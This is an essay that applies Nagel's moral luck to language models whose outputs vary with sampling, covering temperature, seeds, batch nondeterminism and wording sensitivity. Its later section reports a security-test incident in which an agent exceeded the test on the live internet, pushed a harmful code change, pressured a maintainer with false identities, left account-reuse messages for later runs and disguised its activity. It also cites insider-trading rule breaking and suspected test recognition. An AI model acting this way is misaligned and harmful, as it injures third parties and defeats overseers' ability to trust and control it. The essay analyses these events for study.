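# Resultant moral luck and AI models whose sampled outputs differ by chance

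## The moral luck problem and how a model's output is drawn

Moral luck is the puzzle that arises when people judge someone morally for something that depended partly on chance. In the standard example, two drivers drink too much at the same party, drive home, and briefly lose control so that their cars mount the pavement. The first driver hits no one because the pavement is empty, but the second kills a child who happens to be walking there. Most people blame the second driver much more, even though both behaved the same way. A prosecutor would probably charge him with manslaughter and the first driver with a far lesser offence.

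Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, raise a similar puzzle, because chance plays a part in every piece of text they produce. Suppose a company gives a model access to a server and instructs it to free some disk space. The company runs it twice, with the same instructions and the same files. In the first run the model's output is a question to the administrator about an old folder. In the second it is a command that deletes the folder, which held the only copy of a client's records. An engineer who sees only the first run will probably call the model careful. One who sees only the second will probably call it reckless. They are talking about the same model in the same situation, and nobody changed anything between the two runs. (A run is one complete sequence of a model's reasoning, text and actions from a given starting point. Researchers also call it a trajectory.)

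### The Control Principle and four kinds of luck

The drivers pose a moral puzzle because of a principle that most people accept when they hear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it the Control Principle: we are open to moral assessment only to the extent that what is being assessed depends on factors we control. A corollary is that we ought not to assess two people differently if they differ only through factors beyond their control.

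Everyday cases support both claims. People stop wanting to blame a woman for stepping on someone's toes once they learn that another passenger pushed her. When two careful, law-abiding drivers take the same road and a dog runs under the wheels of one of them, few people think worse of that driver. But the drunk drivers also differ only in whether a child was on the pavement, which neither controlled, and people do blame one more than the other. So either the corollary is false or a very common judgment is mistaken.

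The drunk driver comes from Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, an essay that began as a reply to a 1976 paper by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Nagel gives several similar cases. A truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If he never needs to brake hard, he has little to reproach himself with, but if a child runs out and he cannot stop, he will blame himself for a death. An assassin fires, but a bird flies into the path of the bullet, and the penalty for attempted murder is lower than the penalty for murder. In cases of negligence and attempt, Nagel suggests, people seem to judge overall culpability by multiplying the fault in the agent's mind by the seriousness of the result. The lucky and unlucky drivers have the same fault, so the difference in their culpability comes entirely from the result. Nagel also argues that these verdicts are more than emotional reactions after the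 event. Someone who has left a baby in a filling bath can work out on the stairs, before opening the door, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has only been careless if not.

One solution is to keep the principle and judge people by their intentions alone, as Adam Smith recommended in the eighteenth century, while admitting that hardly anyone manages it. Nagel answers that luck affects more than results, and he lists four ways it enters moral judgment.

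Resultant luck is luck in how things turn out, given what the agent intended and did, as with the child on the pavement and the bird in front of the bullet. Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations a person faces. A man who became a concentration-camp officer might have led a quiet life if his firm had moved him to Argentina in 1930, and another man who did move might have become an officer had he stayed. Constitutive luck is luck in one's inclinations, capacities and temperament. Nagel's example is an envious person who warmly congratulates a rival and does nothing to harm him, but whom others still condemn for the envy, though he could not help feeling it. Causal luck is luck in how earlier events determine what one does. If the state of the world before a thief's birth, together with the laws of nature, fixed his decision to steal, then even deciding was outside his control, and the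 problem becomes the old one of free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* treats causal luck as redundant, since constitution and circumstances seem to cover everything that could determine an act. Nagel did not name all four kinds. According to the same article, the label "resultant" comes from Michael Zimmerman and "causal" from Daniel Statman.

A person who applies the Control Principle consistently has to subtract all four kinds of luck, and what remains for moral judgment shrinks, in Nagel's phrase, to "an extensionless point". Nagel did not take this as proof that the principle is false, because people find the principle persuasive again in each new case they consider. He concluded that in a sense the problem has no solution. He also thought that removing determinism would not solve the problem, because an act produced by chance is, from the outside, as much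 a mere event as an act fixed by prior causes. This point matters a good deal for machines that draw at random. Later philosophers have mostly tried either to explain away the extra blame for the unlucky driver or to give up the Control Principle.

Williams, who supplied the phrase "moral luck", explained in *Moral luck*, a postscript to his original paper (Williams, 1995), that he had expected it to sound like a contradiction in terms, since many people think part of the point of morality is to offer "a shelter against luck". His main case was a version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family in hardship to paint on a South Sea island. Nobody can know beforehand whether he will become a great artist, and Williams held that only success could justify the choice. If Gauguin's talent or way of life failed him, that would show the choice was unjustified, but an accident to his hand before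 he had properly started would not show whether it was justified. Williams used the case to argue that moral value is either exposed to luck or is not the supreme value, and he preferred the wider term "ethics" for the whole question of how to live. Many readers find this argument weaker than Nagel's, since the reasonableness of Gauguin's choice seems to depend on what he had grounds to believe when he made it. Nagel objected that Gauguin's later satisfaction may be real without being moral at all. Still, the distinction between luck inside a project and luck from outside it is useful when considering a system whose own workings include a random number.

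### Which judgment is at stake

People who argue about the drivers often misunderstand each other because "judging" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judgments of character (whether a person is good or bad), of acts (right or wrong), of states of affairs (good or bad), and of responsibility, blame and praise.

Luck raises no puzzle about how bad the outcomes are. A dead child is far worse than an empty pavement, and nobody thinks this depends on what the driver controlled. The two drivers look equally reckless in character. Both acted wrongly in driving drunk, though one can dispute whether the second man committed a further wrong by killing. The puzzle is mainly about blame, where the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of whether the unlucky driver is a worse person from the question of whether he is responsible for more.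 Someone can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

In the server example, the loss of the records is a bad event, and the command was the wrong one to issue. Calling the model reckless is a different type of claim, because it attributes something like a character to the model on the strength of one event. It is doubtful that anyone can blame a model in the full sense, but Nagel distinguishes judging that a man is bad from judging that he is a bad thing to have around. An engineer can make the second judgment about a model, and pull it from service, without making the first. But even the second judgment has to rest on something about the model, and it is not obvious that one run is enough to support it. The reason for this doubt lies in where the difference between the two runs came from.

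### From weights to words

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the function. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes three stages of training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across enormous collections of text, then on instructions paired with suitable responses, and finally on pairs of responses in which people have usually marked one as acceptable and the other as not. Prompting the finished model does not change its weights. The prompt is the text a user sends, and it usually follows the developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt.

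The model then produces text one token at a time. For each token in the vocabulary it computes a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. "All" has a logit of 1.2 and gets a probability of 0.44. "The" gets 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The random draw happens when a program picks one of the four, each with its given probability. The program adds the token to the end of the text, the model computes new probabilities from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until a special token marks the end.

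Developers could avoid randomness by always taking the most probable token. In theory, the same prompt would then always give the same output. Jurafsky and Martin explain that in practice this produces generic and repetitive text, so most systems sample. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because a vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are each improbable but together come up fairly often.

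The usual remedy is a setting called temperature, written τ. Before the softmax step the program divides every logit *u* by τ, so that the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the scores unchanged. Below 1, the gaps between the scores widen and probability shifts towards the tokens that already had higher scores. Above 1, the tokens' probabilities become more equal.

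In the server example, suppose that only the tokens "ask", with a logit of 3, and "delete", with a logit of 1, have any real chance at the critical moment. At τ = 1 their exponentials are 20.1 and 2.7, so "delete" has a probability of 2.7 / 22.8, or about 12%. Halving the temperature doubles the scaled logits to 6 and 2, and the probability of "delete" drops below 2%.

| Temperature | Probability of "ask" | Probability of "delete" |
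|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% |

The weights and the prompt are the same in every row, but the person who chose the temperature has made the deletion fifteen times as likely in the bottom row as in the top one. So it makes little sense to describe how a model is inclined to behave without specifying the whole setup. A model's disposition, in the sense that matters here, is the set of probabilities with which it produces each kind of behaviour in a fixed setup, including the temperature.

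The effect also occurs in real systems. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested models as software agents, where a surrounding program lets the model run commands and feeds the results back to it. With the same weights and surrounding program, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of a set of programming tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of 0. Temperature made no detectable difference for another model, Devstral-2.

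### How one draw changes the rest

Because each token joins the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, a draw does more than fill one position. In the textbook example, once the draw has produced "all", the word "the" follows with a probability of 0.77. Had the first draw landed on "your", the model would have computed the next probabilities from a different sentence, and so on to the end. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

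$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Adding up this quantity over every possible run in which the folder disappears gives the model's probability of deleting it. A real model has far too many possible runs for anyone to compute this sum. Researchers can instead run the model many times from the same point, which they call resampling, and count how many runs show a behaviour. The share of runs that show it is the behaviour's rate.

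Bjarnason and colleagues did this on a large scale. They had three models attempt each of 500 real software faults from a public benchmark ten times in every setup, for 60,000 runs in all. With one of the two surrounding programs, DeepSWE-preview had an average chance of 34.4% of fixing a fault at the first attempt. The chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed was 52.9%, and the chance that all five would was 15.5%, so five attempts at the same fault gave a mixture of successes and failures about 37% of the time. Comparing runs token by token showed that pairs often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, and that small early differences grew into different repair strategies. Rounding and the way servers process many requests together also cause variation, so even runs at temperature 0, which in theory involve no random draw, differed.

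*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) shows the mechanism more plainly in a much smaller demonstration, a classroom version of "20 Questions". A student asks yes-or-no questions, and the model answers each with a short reason. The prompt includes a statement that the model is thinking of an object but does not specify one. In the case Tufino reports, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player established that the object was man-made and then asked whether it was relatively small. The model answered "Yes", and that game ended with a lamp as the object.

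The player then asked the second question again repeatedly, with exactly the same history. Of sixteen answers, fourteen were "Yes" and two were "No". The reasons changed with the answers. One "Yes" came with the remark that the object was compact enough to carry, and one "No" with the remark that such things are typically too large. The sixteenth answer was a "No", and the player kept it and continued from there. According to further answers, the object was not fixed in place, transported people and had four wheels. This time the game ended with a car.

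With only sixteen draws, the observed 12.5% rate of "No" is reasonably consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 38%. The game also exaggerates the role of chance by design, since the prompt leaves almost everything open. Tufino points out that questions with a clearer answer, such as whether the object is man-made, gave more stable results, and that on an ordinary physics exercise the constraints of the problem push nearly all the probability onto the correct path. The demonstration therefore establishes that the same weights and the same text can lead to opposite answers, each with a plausible reason, in a loosely constrained situation, but not that models' answers are unstable in general.

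Teachers who tried the game kept asking how the model decides at the start which object to pick. They were assuming it plays as a human would, settling on the lamp first and answering accordingly. Tufino's reply is that the model made no such choice. The service keeps no memory between calls, and the program sends the whole conversation again each time, so at the second question a run that would end with the lamp differed from one that would end with the car only in a random draw that had not yet happened. The engineer who sees the deleted folder and infers that the model is reckless may be making the same mistake, assuming that a settled trait produced the outcome. But she may not be, because a model that deletes the folder in 12% of runs does differ from one that never does, and the deletion is some evidence of which one she has.

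The analogy between the model and the drivers tends to hide a difference. The drivers do the same thing, and chance then makes the outcomes differ. In the server case, chance affects which command the model produces, so the two runs contain different acts. Chance can also affect the outcome afterward, as it does for the drivers, since a folder deleted in another run might have had a backup. The sampled act is what the model does in a run, and the consequence is what happens in the world because of it. Someone who judges the model by how a single run ended is responding to both, and so to two separate instances of luck. This raises the question of whether such a judgment reflects anything about the system or only chance.

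## What makes two runs identically disposed

The philosopher who tells the story of the two drunk drivers stipulates that they are alike in everything except the child on the pavement. Real drivers are never so well matched. One may have slept badly or drive a heavier car, so a critic can always suspect that some hidden difference explains the accident. Two runs of a language model can really be matched, because a company can start the same program from the same text a thousand times. But a change between runs can easily go unnoticed. The prompt may include today's date, or the provider may have replaced the model without changing its name.

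The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on dispositions ties a disposition to a stimulus and a manifestation. A sugar cube is soluble, roughly, if it would dissolve when someone put it in water. A language model can respond to the same stimulus in several ways, so its disposition is a set of probabilities instead of a single response. Two runs are identically disposed if they come from the same setup, because the probability of each kind of behaviour is then the same for both. Only the random draw can explain why one ended with a question and the other with a missing folder.

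Researchers who test AI systems often call a disposition a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally explains a propensity as what a system tends to do, and a capability as what it can do. For example, a model may be able to ask before deleting a client's folder but rarely do so.

### The parts of a setup

To be identically disposed, two runs must first use the same weights, and a shared model name does not guarantee this. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared text from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with text from the weights Meta released. Eleven of the services had a different output distribution. Providers may compress a model to save money, add a watermark or train it further, possibly without telling customers.

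The two runs must also receive the same text, which for an agent includes much more than the user's request. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved or remembered material, the available tools, and the condition of the outside world. In each round, software turns this state into a prompt, the model produces text, a parser turns the text into an action, and the environment returns a result that changes the state for the next round. Differences can enter at every step, for example when a parser rejects a badly formed command and tries again, or when a web page times out.

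The server in the running example is therefore part of the setup too. Both runs have to start with the same files and permitted commands, and the server has to respond to a given command in the same way. If the old folder had doubled in size between runs, nobody could be sure that chance explained the deletion. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes for similar reasons that evaluators should study the agent in its environment instead of the model alone.

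The last part is the sampling settings. Besides temperature, many systems use top-k sampling, which keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. These cut-offs can matter more than temperature. In the server example, "ask" had a probability of 88.1% and "delete" 11.9%. With *p* set to 0.8, "ask" alone reaches the threshold, so the deletion cannot happen at that step.

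Temperature can greatly change how often a model seriously misbehaves. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested seven models on a published scenario in which a model acting as an agent can engage in illegal insider trading. They ran each model 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, and less often at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small 3.2's rate stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rules, though Libert and colleagues could not tell whether these three have a robust disposition to comply or had learned to recognise a well-known test.

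A run of DeepSeek V3.1 at temperature 0 and another at 0.6 are not identically disposed, even though the weights and the prompt are the same. Raising the temperature can also make illegal trades less frequent. It evens out the choice between tokens, but an illegal trade takes many tokens in sequence, and more randomness at each one need not make the whole sequence more likely.

### Fixing the seed

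Computers usually pick tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. The sampling program divides the range from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose stretch contains the next number. In the server example, "ask" covers the stretch from 0 to 0.881 and "delete" covers the rest. A seed that yields 0.52 at that moment leads to the question, and one that yields 0.93 leads to the deletion.

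Anyone who knows the seed can in principle work out the whole run. Hydari and Iqbal express this in two formulas for the same output *Y*:

$$Y \sim D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y = D_\lambda(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\,R)$$

Here *P* stands for the probabilities that a model with weights *θ* computes in state *S*, *D* is the sampling procedure with settings *λ*, and *R* is the state of the random number generator. The output is a draw from a distribution in the first formula, but in the second, where *R* is known, the inputs determine it. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program that loads two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, and gives both the same seed. On matching software, they should produce the same text, token for token, even though both are sampling.

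It is better to leave the seed out of the setup and treat its selection as the random draw. The luck then lies in which seed the program happened to use. If the seed counted as part of the setup, every disposition would be either 0% or 100%. Two runs would be identically disposed only if they did the same thing, and the puzzle about luck would disappear by definition, which seems too easy a solution. The seed also contains no information about the folder, the client or the instructions. A seed that leads to a deletion here may lead to a harmless word in the next conversation, and adding a few words to the prompt can change which token the same random number selects. It would therefore be odd to say that a model is reckless under seed 93.

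*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it claims to run, contrasts two tests. One checks whether the provider's outputs fit the reference model's distribution, and the other checks whether they match the reference model's outputs under a shared seed. Two runs are identically disposed when they sample from the same distribution.

One complication is that someone can choose a seed on purpose. With a deletion rate of 11.9%, a person who wants the folder gone needs about eight attempts on average, and can then save the successful seed and replay it without relying on luck. Another is that a provider might use one seed for everyone. If a thousand customers send exactly the same request with separate seeds, about 119 of them lose a folder. With a shared seed, one draw decides every case, so either all of them lose a folder or none do, though the expected damage is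 the same.

### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature 0 nothing is sampled at random, so the seed should have no effect, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs still differed. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) links such differences to whether the server processes a prompt alone or together with other requests.

Rounding can make a model's output vary even when its input and settings stay the same. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was too small to register. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, attribute the variation to this rounding combined with the arbitrary order in which parallel processors carry out their work. *Defeating Nondeterminism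 in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, disputes the second part of this explanation. According to the lab, no step in the calculations a model uses to produce text depends on which processor finishes first. The lab instead points to batch size, the number of users' requests a server handles together, which affects the order of the additions and so the last digits of the logits. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied it can change which one ranks first.

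The lab tested this by asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size could not affect them, all 1,000 answers were the same. The fix slowed the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

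For the definition, it seems reasonable to count the other requests in the batch as part of the chance, like the seed, because they have nothing to do with the client's folder and the user can neither see nor choose them. Unlike a seed, though, the batch depends on traffic, which follows patterns. If one run happened at a busy hour and the other at night, the two had slightly different probabilities. At ordinary temperatures the difference is probably tiny for any one token. A shift of 0.001 in a logit would move the 11.9% chance of "delete" by about a hundredth of a percentage point. At temperature 0 the same shift could determine which token is chosen if the two were nearly tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) studies the numerical variation as a change in token probabilities and points out that it may also affect performance above temperature 0, so the size of the effect is partly an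 empirical question.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often such variation changes a model's response to harmful requests. He gave four fairly small models, from three developers, 876 harmful requests at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Across all twenty combinations of temperature and seed, the label changed on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. These figures mix temperatures, so they compare runs with different dispositions. With the temperature held at 1, the label changed across the five seeds on 13% to 24% of requests. At temperature 0, where the seed should have no effect, it still changed on 5% to 12%.

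Some of the remaining variation comes from the labelling model, not the models that Larsen tested. For one tested model, the labelling model alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unstable requests was 32% with one labelling model and 27.3% with another. Errors in sorting runs into kinds of behaviour can easily look like chance in the tested model.

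### Different models with the same rate

Chance also plays a part in training. Developers use random numbers, generated from a seed, to set a model's initial weights and order its training data, so repeating the same recipe with a different seed gives a different model. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models with different seeds and measured how far apart their next-token probabilities were. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar, while the smaller models' never did. The seed can also affect safety test results. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that, in the most extreme case, a small Llama model given the same further training on the same data scored either 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed.

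Such models are plainly not identically disposed. The case is less clear when two models happen to have the same rate. Suppose models A and B both delete the folder in 12% of runs. In this setup, if A asks and B deletes, neither was more likely to delete. Now add a sentence to the prompt saying that the folder holds the only copy of the client's records. A's deletion rate might drop to zero while B's stays at 12%. Behaviour in the tested conditions therefore does not uniquely identify the disposition behind it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) illustrates this with a pair of systems that are indistinguishable during an evaluation and diverge only when something disturbs them and then stops.

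The model's reasoning before the deletion might also differ between A and B, even though the rates are equal. In A, the text before the deletion might show the model mistaking the folder for a cache, while in B it might mention the client's records. An auditor who counted only deletions would miss this difference.

For this reason, "identically disposed" is best restricted to runs with the same weights. Two runs of one model have the same probability of every possible continuation in any situation, whereas two models that both score 12% share only that score. A judgment that goes beyond the tested setup could reasonably favour A.

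### The same request in other words

People who say that a model tends to do something usually mean more than that it does so in response to one exact string of text. If an administrator types "clear up some space" instead of "free some disk space", most people would say the model is facing the same situation, but under the strict definition it is in a new setup.

Philosophers have a related dispute about ordinary dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass that survives some falls. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that an object has a disposition if it would manifest it in a suitable proportion of precisely described cases. Vetter (2011), in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts much of this and argues that the descriptions have to be maximally specific. Applied to a model, the proposal gives two notions of disposition. The narrow one is the rate of a behavior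 for one exact text, and the broad one is the average rate over all the texts that would present the same situation. The distinction would matter little if the wording hardly affected the rates.

In their main study, Libert and colleagues tested whether it does. They gave nine models three dilemmas, each of which ends in a single decision that software can detect:

- A monitoring agent finds a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter the intervention code, which company instructions forbid without a manager's approval.
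- A support agent for a smart-home company has instructions to recommend upgrades where they suit the customer. It is dealing with a confused elderly woman who has already turned one down because of the cost.
- An assistant at a financial company knows the answer to a question about how the company handles personal data, but its instructions discourage giving the details, and it should normally just link to the online policy.

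Both options in each dilemma are defensible, and the study did not score models on which one they took. Libert and colleagues worded each scenario five ways, keeping every number and morally relevant fact the same. They also wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness. For example, the price of the upgrade rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. Another 1,000 runs per dilemma used versions with extra information that made one option clearly right. The total was 3,500 runs per dilemma and 10,500 per model, all at temperature 0.7.

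They calculated four scores. Stability measures whether the rate stays the same across wordings, and monotonicity whether it moves in one direction as the stakes rise. Pareto viability measures whether the model takes the clearly right option when there is one. The fourth, decisiveness, is the one closest to the question of luck:

$$D = 1 - 4 \cdot \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$$

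Here *J* is the number of levels of seriousness, which is five, and *p̄ⱼ* is the share of runs at level *j* in which the model took the action, averaged over the five wordings. The score is 1 if the share is always 0% or 100%, and 0 if it is always 50%. The table gives the combined score (the geometric mean of the four scores) for each dilemma and the largest difference in rate that wording alone produced.

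| Model | Chemical leak | Data question | Upgrade | Largest shift from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 points |
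| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 75 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 points |

At one level of seriousness, a change in wording shifted the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by 99 points, from almost never to nearly always. In eight of the nine models, wording alone moved the rate by more than 50 points at some level of seriousness. Smaller edits can also have a large effect. In the insider-trading scenario, Llama 3.3 broke the rules in none of the runs with some fictional company names and in 88.7% of the runs with others.

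On the data question, six of the nine models had a decisiveness score below 0.20. If the rate were the same at every level, that would put it somewhere between 28% and 72%. Libert and colleagues describe this as the same prompt producing opposite verdicts about half the time. The formula alone doesn't show that, because it averages over the wordings first. Suppose three wordings always led to disclosure and two never did. The average would be 60% and the decisiveness score 0.04, although the random draw had no influence on any run. If all five wordings had a rate of 60%, the decisiveness score would also be 0.04, and the draw would decide every case. An identity from elementary statistics separates the two possibilities. With *K* wordings whose individual rates are *pₖ*,

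$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the total variance in the decision. The first term on the right is the variance from the random draw once the wording is settled, and the second is the variance from the wording. For Llama 3.3 on the data question, the study gives a decisiveness score of 0.15 and a stability score of 0.59. Based on these scores, roughly four-fifths of the variance came from the draw and one-fifth from the wording. The description is therefore mostly right for that model, but it may be less accurate for others.

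Some models answered this question consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time at every level, and Kimi K2.6 followed the company's preference for restraint 85% to 90% of the time. The study also has acknowledged limits. Three scripted dilemmas with a yes-or-no decision are a small sample of what agents do. The result also depends on the rewritten versions being morally equivalent, which a reader would have to check against the texts.

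### Two ways to read the instability

Libert and colleagues think two explanations fit their data. On the first, the model has a stable underlying policy, but its outputs also contain errors that depend on the surface form of the text. These errors might come from competing training objectives or from training that generalized poorly to new situations. On the second, the model has no policy beneath its inconsistent behavior. Because it works by predicting the next token, its verdict depends on surface form from the start, and the inconsistency is itself the policy. If the first explanation is right, developers can train models to ignore irrelevant wording. If the second is right, such training can't succeed in principle, and operators have to restrict the environment in which the model works.

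The evidence is mixed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities such as risk aversion as hidden variables that can be estimated, and reports that including them improves predictions of how models perform. That would be surprising if models had no stable propensities, though performance on tasks is very different from moral verdicts. Claude Sonnet's steady preference for disclosure also looks like a policy. But a model's score on one dilemma did little to predict its score on the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question. Perhaps models have settled policies on some matters and none on others, in which case neither explanation is true of a model as a whole.

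On both explanations, two runs from exactly the same text, with the same weights and settings, are identically disposed, and any difference in their outputs comes from sampling. The explanations differ when the wording changes. If there is a stable policy underneath, a run that began with "free some disk space" and one that began with "clear up some space" express the same disposition with different errors. It then makes sense to call them identically disposed in a broader sense, to treat the wording as a second source of luck, and to average over many wordings when estimating what the model is like. If there is no such policy, the two runs have different dispositions, much as two different models do, and an engineer who calls the model reckless has described at most its response to one sentence.

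In practice the administrator may not know whether the luck came from the random draw or from her wording. Suppose the model deletes the folder in 99% of runs under the first wording and in none under the second. Then the random draw had almost nothing to do with the loss of the records. The luck was in which sentence she happened to type, which is closer to Nagel's circumstantial luck than to resultant luck, such as a bird flying in front of a bullet.

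## Whether a random draw is luck in the result or in the choice

When two runs start from the same sentence but end differently, chance made the difference either during the run or after it. Calling this resultant luck, by analogy with the child on the pavement, assumes the model had finished its part before chance made a difference. A real case from July 2026 suggests this assumption is only sometimes true.

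### 122 runs of one security test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In one kind of test, an agent works on its own in a simulated computer network and has to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a comparison of two such networks, using 122 runs across seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, it found a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

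Seventeen of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were involved, which agrees with AISI's total. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs, and the other five models had 44 in total. AISI attributes none of the 19 actions to those five models.

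In the most serious run, the agent submitted a harmful change to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, although it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but it would be a mistake to call this Mythos 5's rate, because the 43 runs had different setups. There were two networks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by permitted means. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but this cannot be the full explanation, since the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed. The runs also affected each other. One agent left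 public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. So a chance event in one run became part of the situation another run faced.

### Three places where chance enters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two people in each of Nagel's pairs as having the same intentions and plans, and differing by chance only in what happens afterwards. Chance affects a model's run at that stage too, but also at two earlier points.

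Some random draws shape the agent's plan. In the July case, the agent first failed with the methods the test intended. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, it then detected that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and wrongly treated an outsider's project there as part of its target. Other draws at that stage might have kept the run inside the network. The draws that led to the outside project changed what the agent was aiming at.

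Other draws affect how a plan already in the text is worded or carried out. Once the agent had decided to use false identities, further draws determined their names and the wording of their messages. Most such draws make no moral difference, but a few can. If the model in the server example plans to delete a cache and an unlucky draw puts the wrong folder name in the command, a harmless plan leads to a harmful act.

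The last place chance can enter is in what happens after the model acts. The maintainer might have been in a hurry that day and approved the change. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, but someone less careful might have opened it on an ordinary computer. The model's probabilities did not affect how either person handled the code.

Only this last kind is plainly resultant luck. If the agent submits the same change word for word in two runs, and one maintainer refuses it while the other accepts, the runs are as closely matched as Nagel's drivers, with the same plan and the same act. But an agent's run usually continues after the world has responded. The refusal became part of the text from which the model computed its next probabilities, and when someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look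 harmless. The maintainer's decision was therefore resultant luck for the submission and circumstantial luck for the cover-up.

Random draws made while carrying out a plan are harder to classify. If the assassin misses because his hand twitches and not because a bird flies past, someone who judges him by his intention alone, as Adam Smith recommended, will judge him the same way in both cases. But the twitch, unlike the bird, changes what the assassin did. An engineer could therefore reasonably call the wrong folder name resultant luck if she judges plans, but not if she judges acts.

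The analogy with the assassin also has an important flaw. His muscles are distinct from his decision, so there is a natural boundary between decision and execution. A language model produces the plan and the command by the same process, one token after another, and nothing in the mechanism marks the point where planning stops. An observer has to draw the line by asking whether a different token at a given point would have changed the run's aim. Researchers can partly measure this by resampling from successive points in the run.

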